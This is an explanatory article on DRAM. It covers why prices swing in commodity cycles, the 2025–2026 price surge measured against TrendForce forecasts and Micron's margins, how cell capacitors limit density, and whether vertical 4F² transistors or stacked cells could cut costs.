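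When the new factories open together, the price can fall below the full cost of production and stay there. In an invented example, a gigabyte costs $2.50 to make, of which $1.50 pays for the building and machines and $1.00 for materials, power and wages. If the price drops to $1.80, the maker loses 70 cents on each gigabyte. If it shuts the factory, it loses $1.50 per gigabyte, because it has already paid for the building and machines. So it keeps producing, its rivals do the same, and the price can fall towards $1.00 before anyone has a reason to stop.

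DRAM is especially exposed to this because it is a commodity. One maker's standard module does the same job as another's. Patel and colleagues point out that makers therefore have to compete mainly on price in a weak market. Makers of logic and analog chips are much less exposed.

Repeated slumps and the rising cost of factories have driven out most DRAM makers. When DRAM was progressing quickly, each new generation needed new factories but only a fairly simple process, so newcomers with enough money could enter the market. Japanese firms overtook American ones in 1981 and held about 80% of the market in 1987, and Korean firms overtook the Japanese in 1998. In the mid-1990s more than 20 companies made DRAM, and the top ten shared 80% of the market. By 2024, the top three, Samsung and SK hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States, held more than 95%, according to Patel and colleagues.

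That share may have fallen since. The top three makers had 87.6% of revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to a ranking by the research firm TrendForce, reproduced in Evertiq's *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026). The Chinese maker CXMT had 9.5%, up from 7.6% one quarter earlier, after its revenue doubled.

The number of DRAM makers affects the long-term price trend as well as the cycle. Twenty makers in a price war pass nearly all their savings on to buyers, while three makers wary of another slump can more easily limit new capacity, which keeps prices further above cost. Having fewer makers could explain part of the slower price decline since 2012, although the match between prices and density leaves little of it unexplained.

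### The rise since late 2025

DRAM prices began to climb steeply in the last quarter of 2025, and TrendForce repeatedly underestimated the rise. In October 2025, its *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* (2025) raised the forecast increase in contract prices for conventional DRAM (all DRAM except HBM) that quarter from 8–13% to 18–23%. These prices actually rose 45–50%, according to Evertiq's *Price rally lifts 4Q25 DRAM revenue 29.4% QoQ*.

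TrendForce first forecast that DRAM prices would rise by 55–60% in the first quarter of 2026, then raised its forecast to 90–95% in *1Q26 Memory Price Outlook Sharply Upgraded as QoQ Increases Hit Record Highs* (2026). Prices rose by 93–98%, according to *Rapid Contract Price Surge Drives 1Q26 DRAM Industry Up 81% QoQ* (2026), which also forecast a rise of 58–63% for the second quarter. *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026) forecast a much smaller rise of 13–18% for the third quarter.

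The outcomes for those two quarters are less certain because the figures are second-hand. In October 2026 the Chinese technology site ITHome reported price rises of about 80% in the second quarter and 40% in the third, based on press reports that TrendForce had cited. The third-quarter revenue figure and the fourth-quarter forecast come from Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026).

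| Quarter | TrendForce's last forecast of the price rise | Reported price rise | Industry revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3Q 2025 | – | – | $41.4 billion |
| 4Q 2025 | 18–23% | 45–50% | $53.6 billion |
| 1Q 2026 | 90–95% | 93–98% | $97.0 billion |
| 2Q 2026 | 58–63% | about 80% (second-hand) | $154.7 billion |
| 3Q 2026 | 13–18% | about 40% (second-hand) | $192.6 billion |
| 4Q 2026 | 10–15% | – | – |

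The two rises that TrendForce confirmed compound to 1.45 × 1.93 = 2.8 at the low end and 1.50 × 1.98 = 3.0 at the high end, so contract prices had roughly tripled by the first quarter of 2026. If the next two quarters matched TrendForce's forecasts, prices in the third quarter of 2026 were 5.0 to 5.7 times their level a year before. With ITHome's figures, they were 7.1 to 7.5 times as high.

TrendForce has forecast too low before, so its forecasts for the third quarter of 2026 may also have been too low. Just before that quarter's prices were settled, *Memory prices defy cooling hopes as AI demand drives fresh 3Q26 hikes* (Li, 2026) reported that suppliers had signalled rises of around 30%, about twice what TrendForce expected.

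Revenue growth suggests that the average price rose by less than 40% in the third quarter. Revenue grew 24.5%, so a 40% price rise would mean that makers shipped 11% fewer bits, but UDN's *TrendForce：第2季DRAM產業營收季增59.5% 供給擴張仍不及需求成長* reports that TrendForce expected shipments to keep growing slightly. Over the whole year revenue grew 4.7-fold, so unless shipments shrank, the average price of all DRAM rose no more than 4.7-fold.

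The contract price of conventional DRAM can rise faster than the average price of all DRAM because the average includes HBM, whose contract prices fell in 2026 according to TrendForce, and because makers don't charge every customer the latest price. In the last quarter of 2025, when contract prices rose by 45–50%, Samsung's average price rose by about 40%, SK hynix's by about 25%, and Micron's by 17%, because Micron had negotiated its contracts earlier. Price ceilings in long-term agreements, which cover nearly half of all purchases, now widen this gap.

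For conventional DRAM as a whole, a five- to sixfold price rise fits the revenue figures better than a sevenfold one. Prices of older types may well have risen more. Nanya and Winbond, two Taiwanese makers that specialise in them, each earned 6.7 times as much in the third quarter of 2026 as a year earlier, although Nanya also sold off part of its inventory. A fivefold rise reverses about 20 years of decline at the 2012–2022 rate, but would have reversed less than four years at the earlier rate of 36% a year.

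The demand came mainly from cloud companies. They were already buying large amounts of HBM for AI, which takes wafers away from ordinary DRAM. In late 2025, as they moved from training AI models to running them for users, they also began to add general-purpose servers. These servers use standard memory modules called RDIMMs, and the new orders came when makers had almost nothing in stock. The makers gave priority to servers, so PC and smartphone companies had to accept similar prices to get any supply. Prices of older types such as DDR3 and DDR4 also rose sharply, even though few AI companies want them, because the three largest makers were phasing them out.

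### Price and cost during the shortage

A fivefold rise in price could in principle mean that DRAM has become more expensive to make. The makers' accounts allow a check. Gross margin is the share of revenue that remains after paying for the production of the goods sold, so

**unit cost = price × (1 − gross margin)**

When the price of a gigabyte rises, the gross margin also rises if the cost stays the same. The margin stays the same only if the cost rises in proportion to the price.

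Micron's revenue was 4.8 times as high in the summer quarter of 2026 as in the same quarter of 2025, while its production costs were 14% higher. *Record fiscal Q4 and full-year revenue driven by AI data center growth* (2025) reports revenue of $11.32 billion for the quarter that ended on 28 August 2025. Mynavi News' *Micronの超絶決算が継続中。年間売上高は1年で3.6倍、粗利益率は86.8%まで上昇* (2026) gives a gross margin of 44.7% for that quarter, and revenue of $54.23 billion and a margin of 86.8% for the same quarter a year later. Micron therefore spent 11.32 × 0.553 = $6.3 billion on the goods it sold in the 2025 quarter and 54.23 × 0.132 = $7.2 billion in the 2026 quarter.

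To get from there to the cost of a bit, one can apply the formula to both quarters and divide:

**new unit cost / old unit cost = (new price / old price) × (0.132 / 0.553) = 0.24 × (new price / old price)**

If Micron's average price rose 4.2-fold, its unit cost did not change. For example, at an invented starting price of $3.00 per gigabyte, the cost would be 55.3% of the price, or $1.66. A year later, the price would be $12.57 and the cost 13.2% of that, again $1.66. Equivalently, the unit cost did not change if Micron shipped 14% more bits.

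The industry's average price rose by somewhat less than 4.7 times. Even if Micron's average price rose by the full 4.7 times, its unit cost would have increased by only about 11%. That increase would explain less than 2% of the rise in price, and the rest went into the margin.

These figures cover all of Micron's products, including flash memory, so the margin on DRAM alone could have been different. The DRAM margin can be estimated from the accounts for the previous quarter, in the spring of 2026. DRAM brought in $31.3 billion, or 76% of sales, according to Fortune (2026), so total sales were about $41.2 billion. S&P Global (2026) reports a gross margin of 84.9% for the company, and a gross profit of $7.9 billion on flash sales of $9.9 billion. Subtracting flash leaves a gross profit of about $27 billion on DRAM, a margin of 86% or 87%. DRAM prices rose by about 60% in that quarter and DRAM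 revenue by 67%, so Micron shipped about 4% more bits than in the quarter before.

HBM's higher price per gigabyte cannot explain the rise in margin either. Tom's Hardware's *Micron now has an 88% margin on consumer memory* shows that Micron's margin on consumer memory was at least as high as its average margin, as expected if a general shortage had raised prices rather than a shift towards better products.

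The method is still rough. HBM costs more to make per bit than ordinary DRAM, while a newer node may cost less, so a change in the mix of products can hide a change in the cost of each. A quarter's costs also partly reflect chips that the factory processed months earlier. Micron's costs may also no longer be so stable. For the quarter after that, it forecasts revenue of $61.5 billion at a margin of about 86%, which implies production costs of $8.6 billion, a rise of about 20% in three months. The accounts alone can't show whether costs would rise because Micron expects to ship more bits or because it expects to pay more to make each one.

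If Micron's unit cost stays the same and its margin returns to 44.7%, its average price will fall by 76%. Even that margin was high by recent standards. Micron's *Fiscal Q4 2025 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025) gives a margin of 41% for the year to August 2025, up from 24% the year before. At a 24% margin, the price would fall by 83%.

### How long a shortage lasts when density grows slowly

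On these figures, *The Kernel's Write* has a good case that the price spike is a temporary departure from a flat trend in cost. The last spike also supports it, since the price had returned to its old level by July 2019. TrendForce expects the rise to slow, but forecasts no fall in prices before 2028. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) gives its forecasts for 2027 as increases of 5–10% in the first quarter, 3–8% in the second, and 0–5% in each of the last two, which would add 8–31% over the year. TrendForce's forecasts have mostly been too low.

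In 2024, before the shortage, Patel and colleagues gave a reason to expect slow recoveries. When density grew quickly, makers could produce many more bits from their existing factories. Now they have to build new ones to add much supply.

When density doubled every 18 months, the same number of wafers held 59% more bits each year. At one doubling per decade, they hold 7% more. If demand jumped by 30% and then stayed level, existing factories could have caught up in about seven months at the old pace by moving to newer nodes. At the new pace they would need almost four years, by which time a maker could have built a new factory.

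The top three DRAM makers will increase their output in 2026 and 2027 mainly by moving faster to newer nodes, according to UDN. They can process only slightly more wafers, by running their lines more efficiently, buying existing cleanrooms (the dust-free halls in which chips are made) and taking space from other products. Micron is spending more on construction, but its chief executive says in Asianet Newsable's *MU Stock Drops After Hours* that most of the increase won't provide cleanroom space until late 2028 or later. Smaller makers could ease the shortage sooner. CXMT is growing fast, and TrendForce expects the Taiwanese company PSMC to expand aggressively now that it has licensed Micron's process.

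TechInsights goes further and claims that the old cycle no longer applies, because AI companies will pay almost any price for memory and PC and phone makers can't reduce the amount they install. Whether AI companies will keep paying depends on how long spending on AI keeps growing. The claim about PC and phone makers is doubtful, because even if they install the same amount of memory in each phone, they can buy less of it by making fewer phones. TrendForce reported in July 2026 that PC and smartphone makers were reaching the limit of what they could afford, and that phone brands were planning production more cautiously because higher retail prices would hurt sales. People have also announced the end of the memory cycle before. Patel and colleagues put the phrase "It's different this time" above a chart of past cycles and rejected it.

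The current shortage can be part of a cycle even if shortages now last longer. Costs determine the level where prices settle, and the time it takes to add supply determines how long they take to get there. Slow density growth keeps that level higher because the cost per bit falls more slowly. If that cost had kept falling by 37% a year, memory would be 84% cheaper to make after a four-year shortage. At 7% a year, it would be about 25% cheaper. Buyers could expect prices far below the previous low after the shortages of the 1990s, but after this one they can expect prices not much lower than those of 2025.

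## Why DRAM cells shrink slowly: the capacitor

The main obstacle to denser DRAM is the capacitor in each cell. Unlike a logic transistor, it can't work with less charge as it shrinks, because the charge has to travel along a wire shared with many other cells to reach an amplifier. If the charge is too small, the amplifier can't distinguish a 1 from a 0. Makers have therefore tried to keep the capacitor's surface large while shrinking its footprint, and it has become a pillar dozens of times as tall as it is wide.

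### How a chip reads one cell

Each DRAM cell has one capacitor, which represents a 1 when full of charge and a 0 when empty, and one access transistor, which acts as a switch. The cells form a grid. A wire called the wordline runs along each row and turns all the access transistors in that row on or off together. A wire called the bitline runs along each column and carries charge to and from the capacitors.

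At the end of each bitline is a sense amplifier, which compares the voltage on the bitline with the voltage on a neighbouring bitline that is not in use. *In-DRAM Bulk Bitwise Execution Engine* (2019) describes the steps of a read:

1. Precharge: the chip brings both bitlines to half the supply voltage and then leaves them floating.
2. Charge sharing: the chip turns on the wordline, which connects the capacitor to its bitline. A full capacitor raises the bitline's voltage slightly, and an empty one lowers it slightly.
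3. Sensing: the sense amplifier detects the small difference between the two bitlines and amplifies it until one is at the full supply voltage and the other at zero.
4. Restoring: the capacitor is still connected to its bitline, so it fills up or empties completely.
5. Closing: the chip turns off the wordline, which traps the charge in the capacitor, and precharges the bitlines for the next read.

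Step 2 destroys the stored bit because it leaves the capacitor close to half voltage, whether the capacitor started full or empty (*Reducing DRAM Latency at Low Cost by Exploiting Heterogeneity*, 2016). Step 4 restores the bit.

A capacitor also leaks when nobody reads it, so the chip refreshes every row by reading and restoring it without sending any data out. DDR5 memory does this every 32 milliseconds, and Patel and colleagues estimate that refreshing can take more than 10% of DRAM's power. Leakier cells would need more frequent refreshes, which would use more power and delay more reads. New Electronics' *DRAM refresher problems the technology is set to encounter* explains that a read has to wait if the chip is refreshing the same bank (a section of the chip).

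### How small the signal is

The size of the signal follows from the fact that charge sharing moves charge without creating or destroying any. Let Cs be the capacitance of the cell, Cb that of the bitline and V the supply voltage. Before step 2, a cell that holds a 1 contains a charge of Cs × V, and the bitline contains Cb × V/2. Afterwards the two share the total at a single voltage, which is the total charge divided by Cs + Cb. Subtracting the starting voltage of V/2 leaves

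**signal = (V/2) × Cs / (Cs + Cb)**

Patel and colleagues give a capacitance of 6–7 femtofarads (fF) for a modern cell and more than 30 fF for the bitline. With a 6.5 fF cell, a 30 fF bitline and a 1-volt supply, the signal is 0.5 × 6.5 / 36.5 volts, or 89 millivolts. The full capacitor holds about 40,000 electrons.

| Capacitance of the cell (fF) | Electrons in a full cell | Signal on a 30 fF bitline at 1 V |
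|---|---|---|
| 25 | 156,000 | 227 mV |
| 10 | 62,000 | 125 mV |
| 6.5 | 41,000 | 89 mV |
| 5 | 31,000 | 71 mV |
| 3.25 | 20,000 | 49 mV |

Halving the capacitor from 6.5 to 3.25 fF cuts the signal from 89 to 49 millivolts. Makers have already come a long way down this table. *Shifting in-DRAM* (2026) takes 25 fF as typical of a 22 nm process. *A review on morphotropic phase boundary in fluorite-structure hafnia towards DRAM technology* gives 10 fF as the required minimum, but chips on the market are below it. Choe, in *DRAM Scaling Trend and Beyond*, expected cells to fall to 5 or 6 fF at the 1c node, although makers would prefer to stay above 6 or 7. (Choe analyses chips for TechInsights, which takes them apart and measures them. DRAM makers call their nodes below 20 nm, from oldest to newest, 1x, 1y, 1z, 1a, 1b and 1c.)

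The 89-millivolt signal also requires a full cell. Once the cell has leaked, V/2 in the formula becomes the difference between the cell's voltage and half the supply voltage. A cell that has leaked from 1 volt to 0.75 gives only 45 millivolts, and at 0.5 volts it gives no signal. So the bit disappears when the cell has lost half its charge, about 20,000 electrons. To keep any signal for 32 milliseconds, the cell must leak less than 0.1 picoamperes, a tenth of a trillionth of an ampere.

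The weak signal delayed the use of the one-transistor cell for years. Robert Dennard of IBM invented it in 1967, but according to Patel and colleagues nobody could read it reliably, and Intel's early DRAM used three transistors per cell to strengthen the signal. Karl Stein of Siemens developed the modern sense amplifier in 1971, but Siemens did nothing with it. Robert Proebsting of the chip maker Mostek independently came up with the same idea, and by 1977 Mostek's chip with one-transistor cells led the market. DRAM has kept the same basic design since.

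### Why the capacitor is so tall

A capacitor consists of two metal electrodes with an insulator, called the dielectric, between them. Its capacitance is

**C = k × ε₀ × area / thickness**

Here k is the dielectric constant, which depends on the material, and ε₀ is a physical constant, 8.854 × 10⁻¹² farads per metre. The area is measured where the electrodes face each other, and the thickness is the dielectric's. *Emerging Applications for High K Materials in VLSI Technology* lists the three ways to keep the capacitance up as a cell shrinks: a larger area, a thinner dielectric or a higher k.

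A flat capacitor would be far too big for a modern DRAM cell. *Shifting in-DRAM* calculates that with hafnium oxide as the dielectric (k = 20), a flat 25 fF capacitor needs plates 1.06 micrometres square. Choe (2025) reports in *Memory Technology Trends & Outlook* that a cell at Samsung's 1b node has an area of 0.00123 square micrometres, so about 900 cells would fit under one such plate.

Makers get the area from height instead. The side of a pillar has an area of π × diameter × height, and only the diameter takes up space on the chip. To reach 6.5 fF with a dielectric 6 nanometres thick and an assumed k of 40, the capacitor needs 110,000 square nanometres of surface, about 90 times the area of the cell. A pillar 20 nanometres wide would have to be 1,750 nanometres tall, an aspect ratio (height divided by width) of 88:1. This calculation treats the dielectric as a flat sheet. Allowing for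 its curve around the pillar reduces the height to about 1,370 nanometres and the aspect ratio to 69:1.

The estimate falls between published figures for the capacitor's aspect ratio. Patel and colleagues write that aspect ratios are approaching 100:1. Semiconductor Engineering reported ratios of up to 30:1 when the 1z node was current, compared with 6:1 for the Burj Khalifa skyscraper in Dubai.

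To halve the cell's footprint with the same capacitance, dielectric and dielectric thickness, a maker must divide the pillar's diameter by √2, or about 1.4. The pillar must also be 1.4 times as tall to keep the same surface area, so its ratio of height to width doubles. The pillar in the unrolled calculation, 20 nanometres wide and 1,750 tall, would become 14 wide and almost 2,500 tall, a ratio of about 175:1. Each further doubling of density would double the ratio again.

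### What limits the height and width

To make the capacitors, a manufacturer deposits a thick layer of material as a mould, covers it with a stencil called a hard mask, and fires high-energy ions through the openings to etch deep holes. Varghese (2021), in *DRAM Scaling Requires New Materials Engineering Solutions*, explains that the ions also wear away the mask. If the mask fails before the holes are complete, the chip is ruined. A thicker mask lasts longer but makes the whole channel deeper, so debris from the etching escapes less easily, and the holes can twist, bend or stop short. Varghese works for Applied Materials, which sells equipment and materials to solve this problem, but Patel and colleagues describe the same difficulty.

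The maker then lines each hole with metal and removes the mould. This exposes the outside of the metal too, which adds surface for storing charge but leaves tall, thin pillars that can lean over and touch, connecting two cells that should be separate. Makers therefore leave a mesh between the pillars to support them. Choe's 2025 measurements show such a mesh, with openings of various shapes, in chips from Samsung, SK hynix and Micron.

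Space between the capacitors is also running out. On Samsung's 1b chip, the wordlines are 32.6 nanometres apart and the bitlines 37.6. If the capacitors stand in the tightest possible honeycomb, their centres are about 38 nanometres apart. A pillar 20 nanometres wide with 6 nanometres of dielectric on each side takes up 32 of those 38 nanometres, which leaves 6 for the second electrode. If each capacitor had half the footprint, the centres would be 27 nanometres apart. A pillar shrunk in proportion would be 14 nanometres wide, but the dielectric would still take up 12, leaving less than one nanometre for the electrode. To make room, the pillar would have to be even thinner, and therefore even taller.

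Storing charge on the inner surface as well creates the same problem inside the hole, because two electrodes and two thicknesses of dielectric have to fit across its width. Filling the hole with metal avoids this but gives up the inner surface. According to Choe, SK hynix and Samsung had already moved from full cylinders to what he calls quasi-cylindrical capacitors by the 1z node.

### The trade between capacitance and leakage

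A thinner dielectric would save space and raise the capacitance, but more electrons would leak through it. *A review on morphotropic phase boundary in fluorite-structure hafnia towards DRAM technology* gives the maximum acceptable leakage as 10⁻⁷ amperes per square centimetre at 0.8 volts. At that limit, a capacitor with a surface of 110,000 square nanometres loses about 20 of its 40,000 electrons between refreshes. An average cell could leak hundreds of times more and still keep its data. The limit is presumably so strict because it has to hold for the leakiest of billions of cells, and because charge also escapes through the transistor.

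The remaining option is an insulator with a higher k. Makers began using high-k dielectrics in production in 2001–2003. *Effect of Plasma Excitation Mode on Rutile TiO2 MIM Capacitors* describes today's standard as a layer of aluminium oxide between two layers of zirconium oxide. Materials with a much higher k exist, but they leak more. An insulator blocks current because its electrons need a certain amount of energy, the bandgap, before they can move freely. *Wafer-scale High-k SrTiO3 Dielectrics with Rational Barrier-layer Design for Low Leakage* (2026) explains that materials with a high k typically have a small bandgap, which makes it easier for electrons to enter from the electrode.

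| Dielectric | k | Bandgap (electronvolts) |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon dioxide | 3.9 | 9 |
| Hafnium oxide | 20 | more than 5.1 |
| Strontium titanate, titanium dioxide | 100 or more | about 3.2–3.3 |

The bandgap for hafnium oxide comes from *Effect of La and Si additives in Zr-doped HfO2 capacitors*, and the last row comes from *Low‐Voltage and High‐k Properties of Bilayer HZO Capacitors*.

One remedy is to add a thin barrier of a material with a large bandgap, but this cancels much of the gain in k. The effective k of two layers is their total thickness divided by the sum of thickness/k for each layer. Replacing one nanometre of a 6-nanometre film with k = 100 with silicon dioxide lowers the effective k to 6 / (5/100 + 1/3.9), or about 20, no better than hafnium oxide alone. A one-nanometre barrier of hafnium oxide would give an effective k of 60, but hafnium oxide blocks electrons less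 well than silicon dioxide.

Choe estimates that keeping capacitance above 7 fF per cell as cells shrink will require a dielectric constant (k) above 50, and names strontium titanate with ruthenium electrodes as a candidate. Ruthenium raises the energy electrons need to enter the dielectric. Its oxide also conducts electricity, so oxidation doesn't add an insulating layer.

### The density record

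Patel and colleagues report that DRAM density grew about 100-fold per decade when growth was fastest, but only doubled in the decade to 2024. Ma and Patterson, who instead measure the capacity of a single chip, write that quadrupling the 8 gigabits of 2014 will take more than ten years, whereas earlier fourfold gains took three to six. That means annual growth fell from 26–59% to less than 15%.

Chip capacity also rises when makers build bigger chips. According to TechInsights' *Revolutionary 32 Gb DRAM Chip*, Micron doubled a chip's capacity from 16 to 32 gigabits mostly by making it much larger, and density increased only slightly. Measurements of bits per area remove the effect of chip size, and several exist for Samsung's chips.

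| Samsung chip | Node | Bit density (gigabits per mm²) | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 gigabits | 20 nm | 0.142 | – |
| 8 gigabits | 18 nm (1x) | 0.189 | 33% |
| 8 gigabits | 1y | 0.237 | 25% |
| 8 gigabits | 1z | 0.299 | 26% |
| 16 gigabits | 1b | 0.447 | 49% over two nodes |

The first two rows come from Choe (2017), the third from an article by Choe on smartphone memory, the fourth from TechInsights and the last from Choe's 2025 presentation. The last gain works out to 22% per node.

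Density rose 2.4-fold between the 2017 and 2025 measurements, or about 11% a year. At that rate it would grow almost threefold in a decade, somewhat more than Patel and colleagues' factor of two. The exact rate is uncertain because these are the dates of the analyses. Patel and colleagues may also have had typical products in mind rather than the newest node. Either way, growth has slowed greatly from 100-fold.

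Makers also narrow their lines less at each node than they used to. Choe reports that Micron's shrink factor, the new feature size divided by the old one, was 0.75 to 0.85 for many years but rose to 0.92 at 1z. A factor of 0.8 reduces each cell to 64% of its previous area, so 56% more cells fit in the same space, while a factor of 0.92 allows only 18% more.

Manufacturers' own figures for a new node call for some caution. All About Circuits reported Micron's claim that its 1a (1-alpha) node was 40% denser than 1z. TechInsights measured a gain of 28%, from 0.247 to 0.315 gigabits per square millimetre, and Micron now also gives 28% for 1a in *1γ (1-gamma) DDR5 DRAM*. Micron claims more than 30% more bits per wafer for its newest node, 1-gamma, according to Mouser's *Micron 1γ DRAM Node-Based DDR5 Memory*.

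### Why smaller cells aren't much cheaper

A 22% gain in density would cut the cost per bit by 18% if a wafer still cost the same to process. But each node adds work. Makers use multiple patterning to print lines finer than their equipment can draw directly. Thy Tran, an engineer at Micron, told All About Circuits that they print a temporary feature, coat its sides with another material, and remove the original, which leaves two features of half the size. Repeating the process gives four. Each round requires more deposition and etching.

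The alternative is extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which uses light of a much shorter wavelength to print finer lines. Patel and colleagues note that EUV didn't raise density much when Samsung introduced it at 1z and SK hynix at 1a. Micron first used it in production at 1-gamma. According to TechInsights' *Micron D1γ 16 Gb DDR5 DRAM*, the traditional ways of scaling have become harder and more expensive, so makers have to combine new lithography with new materials, transistors and capacitors.

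The capacitor has become more complicated too. In Choe's analysis of the Chinese maker CXMT, the dielectric has two layers at the 18 nm node and five at 16 nm. SK hynix's 1b chip also has five. The whole dielectric is only a few nanometres thick, and the maker has to deposit each layer evenly from the top of a very deep structure to the bottom.

*The Future of Memory* argues that smaller cells no longer cost less because they need extra work of this kind, both to etch the capacitors and to form the complex shape that a transistor needs to keep leakage low. Li and colleagues make the same argument, but the two papers share four authors, so the second adds little independent support.

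*The Future of Memory* doesn't give the cost of a wafer, so the claim is hard to check. Samsung's density rose 2.4-fold in about eight years, so the cost of a processed wafer would have had to rise just as much for the cost per bit to stay flat. That is possible, given how quickly logic wafers have become more expensive, but it would be a steep rise.

Makers' behaviour also suggests that costs are not completely flat. Moving a factory to a new node is expensive, yet makers have kept doing it even in years when memory was cheap and plentiful. They have other reasons to move, since chips made on a new node can use less power and the same building can produce more bits. But because makers compete mainly on price, a node that didn't reduce costs would be hard to justify.

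The density figures limit how fast the cost per bit could have fallen. If density grew 11% a year and wafers cost the same throughout, the cost per bit fell 10% a year. If wafers became more expensive, it fell more slowly. The true rate is probably a few percent a year, which is slow enough to support the paper's practical conclusion that very large memories will stay expensive.

### Is the capacitor really the limit?

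A chip with smaller capacitors could still work if its bitlines also had less capacitance. In the signal formula, only the ratio of the cell's capacitance to the bitline's matters. If the cell's capacitance falls from 6.5 to 3.25 fF and the bitline's from 30 to 15 fF, the signal stays at 89 millivolts. Designers can halve the bitline's capacitance by cutting each bitline in half, so that each half serves half as many cells, but the chip then needs twice as many sense amplifiers. If the amplifiers took up 10% of the chip before, doubling them would make the chip 10% larger, which would offset part of the area saved by smaller cells.

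Better sense amplifiers would also help, but they are hard to shrink. A sense amplifier compares two voltages, so its two sides have to match closely, but smaller transistors vary more, as in SRAM. Patel and colleagues consider sense amplifiers at least as difficult to shrink as the memory cells. They have to get narrower as the bitlines get closer together, which makes them less sensitive, while smaller capacitors give them a weaker signal to detect. According to Choe, SK hynix has already changed the shape of the transistors in its sense amplifiers to make them more reliable.

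The wiring also weakens the signal. *Quantifying Memory Cells Vulnerability for DRAM Security* (2026) describes how a falling voltage on one bitline can lower the voltage on its neighbour during a read, when the signal is only tens of millivolts. Placing wires closer together strengthens this effect. Thinner wires also have more resistance, which slows the read.

The same paper describes several ways charge escapes around the access transistor. Some leaks through the transistor to the bitline even when it is off. Some passes through the insulation between the transistor's two contacts, which gets thinner as the cell shrinks. Repeatedly activating a neighbouring row can also drain a cell until it changes from 1 to 0, a fault known as Rowhammer. Even a perfect capacitor would lose charge in these ways. Jung, Min and Kim (2026), in *NOVA*, write that as today's cells shrink, their capacitance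 falls and their resistance rises, which weakens the signal and shortens the time they can hold data. They propose a different cell design, so they have some interest in stressing the limits of the current one.

A large part of a DRAM chip doesn't store data. Cells cover only 57–62% of the 1b chips from the three largest makers, based on multiplying the cell areas that Choe measured by the number of bits. The rest holds sense amplifiers, control circuits and connections. If Samsung halved the area of its cells and changed nothing else, density would rise by about 40% instead of doubling.

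DRAM cells have shrunk more slowly than the circuits around them. Between Samsung's 18 nm and 1b chips, the area of a cell fell by a factor of 2.1, while the area of other circuitry per bit fell by a factor of about 2.6. The difference is partly because the newer chip spreads some of its circuits over twice as many bits. Still, this suggests that the cell has limited density more than the surrounding circuits have. The capacitor is the hardest part of the cell to make, but the transistor and the sense amplifier determine how small it can be.

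That flexibility helps explain why forecasts of a hard limit have failed. Jim Handy of Objective Analysis told Semiconductor Engineering that the industry's official roadmap once set 90 nm as the limit for DRAM, and that makers had since reached 16 nm. Choe later wrote that 14 nm would be the last node for the existing design with a cylindrical capacitor. But Choe measured a feature size of about 12.5–13 nm for 1b, and Jung and colleagues give 11.3 nm for 1c, which is now in mass production.

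Choe's forecast assumed that makers would keep the cylindrical capacitor, which they had begun to change, so it was less wrong than it looks. Whenever makers passed a supposed limit, they used a taller capacitor, a new dielectric or a more sensitive amplifier. The forecasts were wrong about where shrinking would stop, but shrinking did become slower and more expensive. Choe now expects the current cell layout to end at about 10 nm, after which makers would have to stand the transistor upright or stack the cells in layers.

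## Vertical transistors and stacked cells as ways to cut DRAM cost

DRAM makers have two ideas for fitting more bits on a wafer without printing ever finer lines. They could stand each cell's transistor on end, so that it takes up less area, or stack many layers of cells. Upright transistors would raise density only once, by at most half. Stacking could keep raising it, as it has for flash memory, but nobody has yet shown that stacked DRAM would cost less to make.

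### From 8F² to 4F²

Engineers measure the area of a memory cell in units of F², where F is the width of the narrowest line the process can print. Manufacturers can shrink a cell by printing finer lines, which reduces F, or by improving the layout so that the cell takes up fewer F². DRAM used an 8F² layout until 2007 and has used a 6F² layout since, according to Patel and colleagues. At the same F, that change made each cell 25% smaller and let a third more cells fit in the same space. An SRAM cell, which has six transistors, takes up about 120F².

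In a single layer, a cell can't be smaller than 4F². Each cell sits where a wordline crosses a bitline. A line is F wide and needs a gap of F before the next one, so the lines repeat every 2F. Two sets of lines at right angles divide the chip into squares of 2F by 2F, or 4F². Once cells reach that size, makers can increase density only by reducing F or adding layers.

Today's transistors don't fit in such a square because their contacts for the bitline and capacitor sit side by side. A vertical channel transistor puts everything in one column. The bitline runs along the bottom, the channel rises from it through a surrounding gate, and the capacitor stands on top. The channel can then be long enough for the transistor to switch off properly without taking up more of the chip. Patel and colleagues consider this design harder to manufacture overall, although some steps get easier.

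### How much denser the chip would be

At the same F, a 4F² cell is a third smaller than a 6F² cell, so 1.5 times as many fit in the same area. The gain for a whole chip is smaller because cells cover only about 60% of it. If the cells shrink by a third and everything else stays the same, the chip shrinks to 0.6 × 0.67 + 0.4, or 80% of its original area, and density rises by 25%.

At the recent rate of about 11% a year, makers take two years to increase density by 25%, compared with about six months when density doubled every 18 months.

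Makers hope to gain more by building the surrounding circuits on a separate wafer and bonding it to the cell wafer, which puts the circuits above or below the cells. Jung and colleagues cite a result for 6F² cells in which this reduced the chip to about 72% of its original area, a 1.39-fold gain in density. They multiply this by 1.5 to get a total gain of about 2.1. That total is correct only if everything left on the cell wafer shrinks by a third. If only the cells shrink, the chip ends up at 52% of its original area, a gain of about 1.9.

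But doubling the bits per chip area doesn't double the bits per dollar, because each chip now uses silicon from two wafers. The second wafer has no capacitors and should be much cheaper, but the maker still has to process and bond it. Samsung claims that bonding gives its 4F² design over 20% more chips per wafer, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT president says company’s first 4F² DRAM will be a server DDR5*. With 20% more chips, bonding lowers the cost per chip only if it adds less than 20% to the total processing cost.

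### Whether the capacitors would fit

Micron abandoned 4F² DRAM in October 2026 after two decades of research. Scott DeBoer, its president and chief technology officer, said that capacitor spacing sets the density, regardless of the transistor underneath. He called the advantage of 4F² "a bit of a myth", according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron pulls the plug on future 4F² DRAM*.

If the cells in Samsung's 1b chip were a third smaller, the centres of the capacitors would be about 31 nanometres apart instead of 38, but a pillar with its dielectric already takes up 32. To leave 6 nanometres for the second electrode, the pillar could be only about 13 nanometres wide. It would then have to be about 1,900 nanometres tall to hold the same charge, giving it an aspect ratio of roughly 150:1, compared with 69:1 for the present cell by the same calculation.

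The F² labels are also approximate. With a feature size of 12.5–13 nanometres, a 6F² cell should cover 940–1,010 square nanometres, but Choe's measurements of the 1b chip give about 1,230. Moving from a 6F² to a 4F² design therefore won't necessarily shrink the real cell by a third.

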